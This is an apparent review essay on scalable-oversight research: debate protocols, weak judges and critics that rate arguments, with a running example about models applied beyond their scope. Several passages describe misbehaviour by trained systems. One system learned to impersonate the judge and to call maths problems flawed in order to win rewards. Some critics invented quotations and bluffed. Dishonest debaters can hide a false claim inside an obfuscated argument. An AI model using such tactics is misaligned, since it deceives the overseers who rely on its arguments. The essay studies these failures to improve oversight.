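Even an opponent who notices the premise may have no reason to mention it. Suppose that fishers in a town are taking too many fish, and the judge has to choose between government quotas and selling the fishing grounds to private owners. Both debaters treat the fishers as players in a game whose rules they can't change. Ostrom's account of Alanya, where the fishers worked out their own system for sharing the fishing spots, counts against that assumption, but citing it could weaken both debaters' cases.

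Neither debater gains by bringing up Alanya, because it would weaken the cases for quotas and private ownership about equally, and the winner depends only on how the two compare. The judge has to pick one and cannot answer that the model leaves open whether the town needs either. The winning recommendation then appears to have survived an adversarial test, although nobody tested the premise that both recommendations share. This too is an analysis of incentives, not an experimental result.

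An obvious remedy is to let debaters defend a third answer, "the model does not settle this", but a system might then learn to give this answer whenever a question is hard. A training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) hints at this risk. Without an opponent, the system learned various tricks to win over the judge, including declaring that a mathematics problem was flawed. An opponent would therefore need to be able to challenge the third answer like any other.

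Physics debates have mostly excluded such cases. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer, and Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who tells the debaters what a question means and can read similar problems to learn which simplifications are usual. This is a good way to keep a debate from turning into an argument about definitions, but it means somebody has already decided which idealizations to accept.

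While choosing questions, however, Barnes and colleagues found some evidence in debate's favour. Several questions looked promising until the researchers tried to build an argument for the wrong answer and realized that the question was underspecified and another answer was quite reasonable. This is an anecdote about preparing an experiment, but exposing such gaps is close to what an overseer would want a debate to do.

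### Faults that neither debater can find

In the case of line 6, the opponent knows where the fault is. Barnes and Christiano identified a harder case, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a large argument whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, but neither can find the fault.

A debater can defend a false claim F by splitting the argument into so many statements that a judge is unlikely to find the false one. The debater chooses an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then split each statement in the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance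 of finding it.

The opponent can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere in the argument. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge can't easily tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments with mistakes the opponent couldn't locate for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims even when less than half written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

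An overextended argument could have the same structure. An author could break the applicability claim into 40 claims that the town resembles the model in one respect or another, instead of leaving it out. An official who has watched many harbours might rightly doubt that the model fits and still not know which of the 40 claims is wrong. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of their trust in a concept comes from experience. Judging whether a model fits a case often depends on such experience.

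Sometimes an argument overextends its model even though no single claim is wrong. For example, ten omissions may each be negligible but have a significant combined effect. An opponent who can contest only one claim at a time will then lose every challenge.

### Assigning probabilities to subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, to deal with obfuscated arguments. The opponent no longer has to find the fault. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A round goes as follows:

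1. The estimator has already given a probability for the claim under discussion. The prover says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover lists subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them, including how they depend on each other.
3. A fixed rule combines the subclaims into an answer to the claim. The prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities disagree with the old one in the direction that the prover predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
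4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large secret primes. Both players can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. If only one claim is false, an opponent in ordinary recursive debate would have to guess which. The estimator can say that each claim has a 10% chance of being false and that exactly one is. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the estimator will be off by about 0.01. The prover can't gain much, because it doesn't know where the estimator is wrong either.

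Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for this protocol, where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ, explained below, measures how sensitive the argument is:

- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is stable enough, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average payoff below the fraction of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. So wrong answers don't pay.

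The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims in each round. This term is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few subclaims at a time. The results hold on average over many questions and don't guarantee the right outcome in any particular debate. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

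An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 20 out of 30 did. That claim fails only if the answers for at least five of the 20 favourable studies are wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 20 of its steps, ρ is 20, because a 5% chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail if no two errors occur together.

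A correct proof may lose the debate if it depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. A dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion while raising only a slight doubt about each step, and the prover earns little by exposing a doubt that small. The protocol can't distinguish this proof from one with a hidden fault, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is right to be suspicious of such arguments. For mathematics, they suggest using computer-checked proofs instead.

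Probabilities don't help with a premise that nobody has listed. Suppose the estimator gives the verdict "rational agents cannot cooperate" a probability of 10%. The prover says this is too low and lists lines 1 to 5. If the estimator honestly rates all five near 100%, and they establish the verdict under the fixed rule, the prover gains about 0.9 before weighting. If the estimator instead marks one of the lines down, the prover can take that line to the human judge, who will confirm it. In both cases the estimator is penalized for correctly giving the verdict a low probability.

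This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the rule for combining subclaims is correct, an assumption that is false in an overextended argument. If the debate rules required the prover to list "the agents will not meet again" as a subclaim, the estimator could give it a probability of 5%, and the argument would then add at most 5% to the verdict's probability. The estimator wouldn't have to prove that any particular agents will meet. Probabilities suit applicability claims, which are often a matter of degree, but something else has to bring the claim into the debate.

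AI systems trained on this game may not behave as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of the game with trained language models, for reasoning about long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the debate could still fail, as their title indicates.

### What a critic adds for a weak judge

Most experiments comparing debate with consultancy measure whether the judge reaches the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024, which found that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In many of those experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*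 (2024) reported that training the debaters improved judges' accuracy further.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the benefit when the judge couldn't read it therefore came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking. This is still somewhat encouraging for detecting overextension, since an opponent may know a fact about the target that the judge doesn't, such as that the fishing crews meet every season.

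In their own experiments, published in May 2026, the judge saw the whole problem. A stronger system proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker system judged whether it was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

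| Proposer and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
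| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's view instead of checking it. This explanation is a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals.

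The puzzles are the closest of these tasks to overextension, because a rule can fit every example and still be wrong for the new grid. Most of the judges' errors on the puzzles came from adopting the proposer's view of the puzzle. A critic who offered a different rule, or showed that the proposed one led to an inconsistent result, gave the judge a reason to question that view. This is evidence that a critic can help with a mistake in a framework. But the judge could test each rule against the examples provided, whereas an overseer reading about fishing crews usually has no such examples. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might also reveal a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but say they did not test this.

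### Training systems to debate

Training a critic to win debates might make it better at finding assumptions. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class system on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker system, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and supplied the rewards. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a copy of the system being trained also argued that the solution was wrong, and each side received a higher reward when the judge favoured it.

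Without a critic, the system increasingly learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the system's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
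|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on the right answers. The gain at the peak is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important in practice, because nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the right answers.

These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, critiques grew longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Explaining why a model doesn't apply could easily take more than 150 words, especially if the judge doesn't know the subject. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics often invented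 quotations and bluffed, although a rebuttal from the author improved the judge's decisions.

The arguments the critics learned to make are more informative about overextension than the accuracy figures. The critics learned to point out steps that the author had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. They also learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, and Kenton and colleagues call them nitpicking. The label is usually fair for competition problems, because the intended domain is clear. But in an argument about fishing crews, asking which cases the conclusion covers may be the most important objection. Training a critic on problems where questions of scope rarely persuade the judge is unlikely to make it good at raising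 them.

The judge also based its decision only on whether the final answer was right, so a critic that found a missing premise in a solution with the right answer was supposed to lose. This made the critic's job harder, because it might have had to work out the right answer itself rather than just spot a flaw in the reasoning. Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than the baseline. That isn't strong evidence against letting a judge say that a question can't be answered from the model, because every problem in this experiment had an answer.

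### Resolving a disagreement instead of winning it

The incentives change if neither system has to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI consultants who began with different answers tried to work out together which one was right. In each turn they looked for the crux of their disagreement, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI system read the discussion and gave a final answer. On average across three sets of expert-level questions, this judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer. A coin toss between the two starting answers would do about as well as the standard debate. In some conditions, the gain over debate was as high as 27.5 percentage points.

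A system that no longer has to defend a bad answer can admit that its premise was wrong, which an author in a debate rarely does. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason in good faith, and the procedure offers little protection against any who don't. Their main tests also use only cases where the consultants disagree and one of them starts with the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues define a crux as a disputed premise, inference or subquestion that appears in the mismatch between the two arguments. A debate restricted to cruxes can therefore miss an unstated premise that both consultants share. If both treat the fishing crews as players who meet once, they won't discuss that premise. They may settle a disagreement about the payoffs and pass on an agreed answer without examining the shared premise. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts an agreed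 answer. And since a consultant can only keep its own answer or adopt the other's, neither can conclude that both answers depend on the wrong model.

### Judges who already believe something

A good objection has no effect if the judge's earlier beliefs outweigh it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate and choose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief that made the false statement more attractive. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged research into them, when it actually restricted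 an existing market.

In the main test of debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, so each result comes from a much smaller group. Accuracy of 57.6% is also only modestly better than guessing between two statements, although many of these judges started out misinformed.

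AI judges responded less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models were far more accurate than the people before the debate, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

The human result is relevant to overextension because the mistaken belief was a background assumption. An opponent who has to show that supersonic travel was restricted will probably mention that it existed. But one debater had a reason to correct the belief, because the true statement depended on correcting it and the researchers told each debater to stick to a matching general position. In a debate between fishing quotas and private ownership, neither debater has such a reason to correct the judge's belief that fishers can't make their own rules.

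If people had abandoned the mistaken general belief, they should also have done better on other questions about the same topic. When Carro and colleagues asked such a question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. So it is unclear whether a debate changes how people think about a subject or only their answer to one question about it.

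Weighting and combining the answers of several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges' answers significantly improved accuracy. Some debate protocols tolerate a judge who is wrong a fraction of the time, but a shared assumption can make most judges wrong about the same questions.

Good results with human judges may also depend less on checking than they seem to. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 study in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The study used ordinary conversation, not debate. On a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions themselves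 when they already knew the answer and deferred to the model on the rest. They found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where people could seldom know the answer in advance.

Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% on average. A model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, they score 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%. This beats either one alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the model's answers. If the model improves to 99%, the person adds less than half a point and still accepts every error the model makes on questions the person can't answer. An overseer who doesn't already know a model's limits is in the same position.

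Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test of debate, with 192 people and an early version of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. These were short, one-turn debates with an old model, so they are weak evidence of what a longer exchange with a current system could do.

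In the main experiment, 106 people judged a model's answers to questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and could research them online. Half of them also received questions from the model to guide their research, but these gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. This could be partly due to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output) and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes). An overextended argument could make even an unbiased judge more confident. For example, a judge who looks up the first five lines of the prisoner's dilemma argument will find that textbooks confirm every one.

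## Whether critics can find the fault and rank it correctly

A judge who has looked up and confirmed the first five lines of the prisoner's dilemma argument still needs someone to point out that the problem is in line 6 and explain why. An AI critic may instead miss the problem, blame a line that is fine, or list the right objection among ten without indicating that the other nine don't matter.

Producing a criticism, locating the faulty step and judging how much a criticism matters are separate tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. Producing criticisms is easy because every model contains false assumptions. The objection "the assumptions are unrealistic" applies to the pendulum formula at 90 degrees, but also at 5 degrees, where the formula is accurate. A critic that made this objection to every argument would catch every overextension but wouldn't help the overseer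 tell which arguments were overextended. So a critic is useful here mainly if it can judge which false assumptions change the conclusion.

Early studies of critics mostly measured how many flaws they helped people find. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). But this measure gives trivial flaws the same weight as fatal ones.

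### Locating the faulty step

FindTheFlaws is a set of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have marked each solution as correct or recorded what is wrong with it and where. The original long paper appeared in March 2025. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published a shorter conference version, also called *FindTheFlaws*, with results for newer systems.

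They recorded the errors because an overseer can reject a bad argument for a bad reason. Suppose an overseer rejects the conclusion that "rational agents cannot cooperate" because real people aren't rational. The decision is right, but the same reason would lead the overseer to reject every sound conclusion about rational agents.

In the tests, an AI system read a question and a proposed solution, labelled the solution correct or incorrect, and described any error it found. Another AI system then checked whether the description matched the expert's. The table gives the best result by any tested system on each task. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

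| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Flawed cases in which the system described the right error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Applying mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with faulty reasoning that are right about whether a program works | not tested | 40% |

Some systems were much better at detecting an error than at describing it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at describing the error.

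The 294 cases in the last row are the closest to overextension. Their conclusions were true, so the critic could not use them to tell that the reasoning was bad. An overextended verdict that is right by luck, such as the advice to two strangers who really will never meet again, is hard to fault for the same reason. Human programmers did even worse on these cases, matching the recorded error only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues note that such low agreement may mean the task is partly ambiguous as well as hard.

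Having a correct solution for comparison also helps critics find the error. When o3 was given the correct and flawed solutions to a science question together, its choice of the first error matched the expert's 79% of the time. The best system that was given only one solution matched the expert 69% of the time. An overseer reading the argument about fishing crews has no correct version to compare it with.

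An expert can point to the sentence that contains each of these errors. In the prisoner's dilemma argument, the fault is an unstated premise, so a critic might correctly mark line 6 and still give the wrong explanation. The systems also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones probably do better.

### Rating how much a criticism matters

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built for judging criticisms, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It covers what the paper calls conceptual questions, which have no answer to look up and no agreed method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. Most of philosophy and parts of decision theory, politics and AI safety consist of such questions.

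The dataset is based on the idea that people can agree on the quality of an argument more easily than on its conclusion, especially when they see the argument in context. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection is sensible, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if the author has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases. They make the second judgement by checking the objection against the scope of the claim.

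Each entry pairs a position, usually a short argument, with a criticism of it. Experts read both and give seven scores between 0 and 1:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the criticism refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the criticism that is true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
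- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing.
- Single issue is whether it keeps to one point.
- The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, and the rater adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

#### A plausible criticism that is wrong

In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

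The argument's first premise only reports what somebody believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. According to one plausible-sounding but mistaken criticism, the argument fails because this premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the criticism overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

Another criticism places the moral claim in the second premise. Saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts scored this criticism 0.95, 1 and 1. Both criticisms conclude that the argument fails because a premise contains a hidden moral claim, so an overseer who saw only the wrong criticism would reach the right decision but misunderstand why the argument fails. A critic that accepts either explanation would be little help with another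 argument whose false assumption is just as well hidden.

#### A true criticism that scores low

Another position is that elections should use approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The claimed advantages are that the system is simple, prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote, encourages a wider range of candidates, and lets voters be honest without having to think strategically. A critic disputes the last advantage. Suppose Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, although voting for both would express her views better.

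The experts judged this criticism almost entirely correct, with correctness scores from 0.96 to 1, but gave it overall scores of about 0.3. The criticism doesn't undermine the other advantages, and part of this one may still hold.

| Expert | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
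| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The table also shows why the researchers multiply the two scores. Finnveden and Nguyen differ by 0.39 on strength but by less than 0.05 on the product. A rater can treat the criticism as a strong attack on a small claim (voters sometimes have to think strategically) or as a weaker attack on a larger one (approval voting avoids the problems of strategic voting). Both readings are reasonable and give about the same product. A product of 0.25 means that someone fully convinced by the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

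Because the scores are multiplied, a criticism also needs both strength and centrality to score well. Of the three objections to line 6 of the prisoner's dilemma argument, "real people are not perfectly rational" has almost no centrality, and "the payoffs are invented" has almost no strength, since the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. "The players might meet again" should score close to 1 on both if it includes the calculation for repeated play.

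#### Generic and obvious objections

The rubric gives no credit for complaints that would fit any argument, so "The position does not justify its claims" should normally score zero. If a critic calls a particular claim unjustified but gives no reason to doubt it, the strength is still low unless the claim is obviously suspect. By these rules, "the assumptions are unrealistic" would score almost nothing, while "This assumes that rational agents never meet twice" would earn some credit without a calculation and much more with one.

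Raters also give little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that the author must already have known it and that it is compatible with the position. For example, if the position is that people should adopt a policy because it has a certain advantage, a critic who says only that policies can have other disadvantages adds nothing.

Whether an argument already accounts for an objection can depend on how the author words the conclusion. For example, every game theorist knows that players may meet again. A critic deserves no credit for raising this against "in a single round, each player does better by defecting", because the two are compatible, but it is a valid objection to "rational agents cannot cooperate". A critic that compares the objection with the model, and not with the author's conclusion, could easily dismiss it as something everyone knows.

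Critics can also overextend, by attacking a stronger claim than the author made. In an example from the rubric, the author claims that an AI system's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. The critic describes a system that remembers a great deal and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such a system is always dangerous, which the author never made, so the critique's centrality is very low.

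One rule in the rubric may make overextension harder to detect. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading on which the criticism is weakest. This is fair to authors, but it can also protect a vague verdict. If "rational agents" could plausibly mean agents who meet once, the objection about repeated play may get a low score, even though most readers will take the sentence more broadly. To score well, the critic would have to say that the broad claim is false and that the narrow one doesn't apply to fishing crews who meet every season.

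#### How well the experts agree

Four experts independently rated the same 52 criticisms, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences. They were told to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. On the criticisms that all six had rated, each expert's initial scores differed from the group's final average by 0.06 to 0.15. After discussion, they differed by 0.04 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best AI system tested at the time, differed from the final average by 0.15. Each of these figures is a weighted average of the differences on each part of the rubric.

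In one case, the experts largely agreed on how strong a criticism was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This agreement and the narrow range of final scores give some support to the idea behind the dataset. However, most of the raters co-wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a proposal that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts gave this objection overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because they disagreed about how far the proposer had already taken it into account. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice. The same dispute is likely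 to arise over what a model leaves out, because the author can nearly always say that the omission was deliberate.

### How well AI systems rate criticisms

The paper's version of LMCA, dated September 2025, contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions, with 1,458 expert ratings. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 criticisms of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

On the earlier version, the researchers tested whether AI systems could put criticisms of the same position in the right order. A system that reversed two criticisms lost the difference between their expert scores. It would lose about 1 for reversing the two criticisms of the Aunt Dahlia argument, but only 0.02 for reversing two that an expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43. GPT-5 lost 0.080 on average, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. An overseer who has time to read only one objection to each argument needs this ability to rank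 criticisms.

Letting a system reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well.

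*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results, using a combined measure. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, a consistency test 20%, and a set of 407 decision theory questions the remaining 20%. The consistency test checks, for instance, that a system doesn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing.

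On 10 August 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). The estimated ceiling is about 91 rather than 100, because noise in the expert ratings would limit even perfect judgement to about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the score (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start nearing their ceiling around August 2027.

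AI systems are therefore improving quickly at judging arguments, but as of August they were still clearly worse than the experts. The index measures only indirectly whether a critic can recognize when an argument goes beyond its model. Forty per cent of it is unrelated to criticisms, and the LMCA part averages over many kinds of objection, of which doubts about a model's assumptions are only one.

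The LMCA score is also of little use for deciding where a critic should set its threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between a system's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A constant error does not affect correlation. If experts rate three criticisms 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and a system rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect. But an overseer who reads only the criticisms rated above 0.5 would read one using the experts' ratings and two using the system's.

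Systems may also learn to judge criticisms by their style. In the 2025 version, AI-written criticisms were disproportionately weak and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a system could do fairly well by guessing who wrote each one.

### Criticism in scientific writing

Peer review is closer to an overseer's work than philosophy is, because reviewers have to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) tested AI systems on seven tasks drawn from papers, reviews and grant proposals. In one task, the system read a reviewer's comment and a sentence from the authors' reply, and said whether the sentence accepted the comment, disputed it or did neither. OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

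Following such exchanges matters for detecting overextension, because an author may concede that an assumption is false but leave the verdict unchanged. A critic that can't tell a concession from a rebuttal will miss this. But the result may exaggerate the weakness. A far smaller system trained on similar examples did better than o3, which suggests that o3 may just not have learned where the annotators drew the line between the categories. The large systems in the study also date from 2025.

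Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that AI systems can reorganize existing arguments but cannot construct new ones. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because they scored replies to reviewers by how closely they matched what the human authors had written. A good reply that made a different point would have scored badly.

Another of their tests shows how a high success rate can mislead. The system had to say whether a sentence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or was no help either way. o3 was right 99% of the time, but about 98% of the sentences were no help, so a system that always gave that answer would have been right about 98% of the time. Success rates for critics that look for overextension can mislead in the same way if most arguments don't overextend.

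### How many flags are right

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 arguments, of which 10% overextend a model. A critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the others.

- It flags 80 of the 100 overextended arguments.
- It flags 180 of the 900 sound ones.
- Of its 260 flags, 80 are right, which is about 31%.

The critic is still informative, since a flag raises the chance of overextension from 10% to 31% and the absence of one lowers it to about 3% (20 in 740). But more than two-thirds of flags are false alarms.

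The result depends heavily on how common overextension is, which nobody knows. The studies of related errors found rates from under 3% of sentences in one group of AI-written papers to 93% of the main conclusions of one research system. With the same critic, the share of correct flags would be:

| Arguments that overextend | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 27% | 60% |
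| 93% | 98% |

A critic can therefore seem excellent in a test where half the arguments are flawed, with 80% of its flags correct, but a smaller share of its flags may be correct when an overseer uses it on arguments from more careful authors.

Reducing false alarms would make the critic's flags more reliable than catching more overextensions would. If the critic caught all 100 overextensions, only 36% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80 but flagged just 5% of the sound arguments, 64% would be right. To avoid false alarms, the critic has to recognize when an assumption is false but harmless, which is the judgement that LMCA tests.

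#### The overseer's attention

LMCA's experts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a criticism of a short position. If checking a flag takes 10 minutes, the 260 flags will take about 43 hours, 30 of them spent on false alarms. That is still much less than the 167 hours needed to check all 1,000 arguments at the same speed. An overseer who never made a mistake would spend 100 minutes per overextension found when checking every argument and 33 minutes when checking only the flags, but would miss the 20 overextensions the critic didn't flag.

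Real overseers make mistakes. If this one accepts 70% of the correct flags and 30% of the false alarms, they will reject 56 overextended arguments and 54 sound ones. If flags arrive in random order, there is also about a one in six chance that the first five are all false alarms, and an overseer who has wasted an hour on those may begin to skim the rest.

Unlike a smoke alarm, an AI critic can give its reasons. If it writes that the fishing crews meet every season and includes the calculation, the overseer may need only a minute to see that the point is serious. Dismissing a complaint that real people aren't perfectly rational takes no longer. False alarms take the most time when the reason given is clear and relevant but mistaken, as in the wrong criticism of Aunt Dahlia.

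A second critic could filter the first critic's flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and their judgements were independent, both critics would flag 64 real overextensions and 36 sound arguments, so 64% of the arguments flagged twice would be real overextensions. But if their judgements had a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between AI systems' answers, both would flag 68 real overextensions and 72 sound arguments, and the share would drop to 49%.

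#### Training against a critic

A developer could also use the critic in training, by penalizing an AI system each time the critic flags one of its arguments. On average, this training discourages overextension even though 69% of the penalties fall on sound arguments. This is because an overextended argument has an 80% chance of a penalty and a sound one only 20%, however common overextension is.

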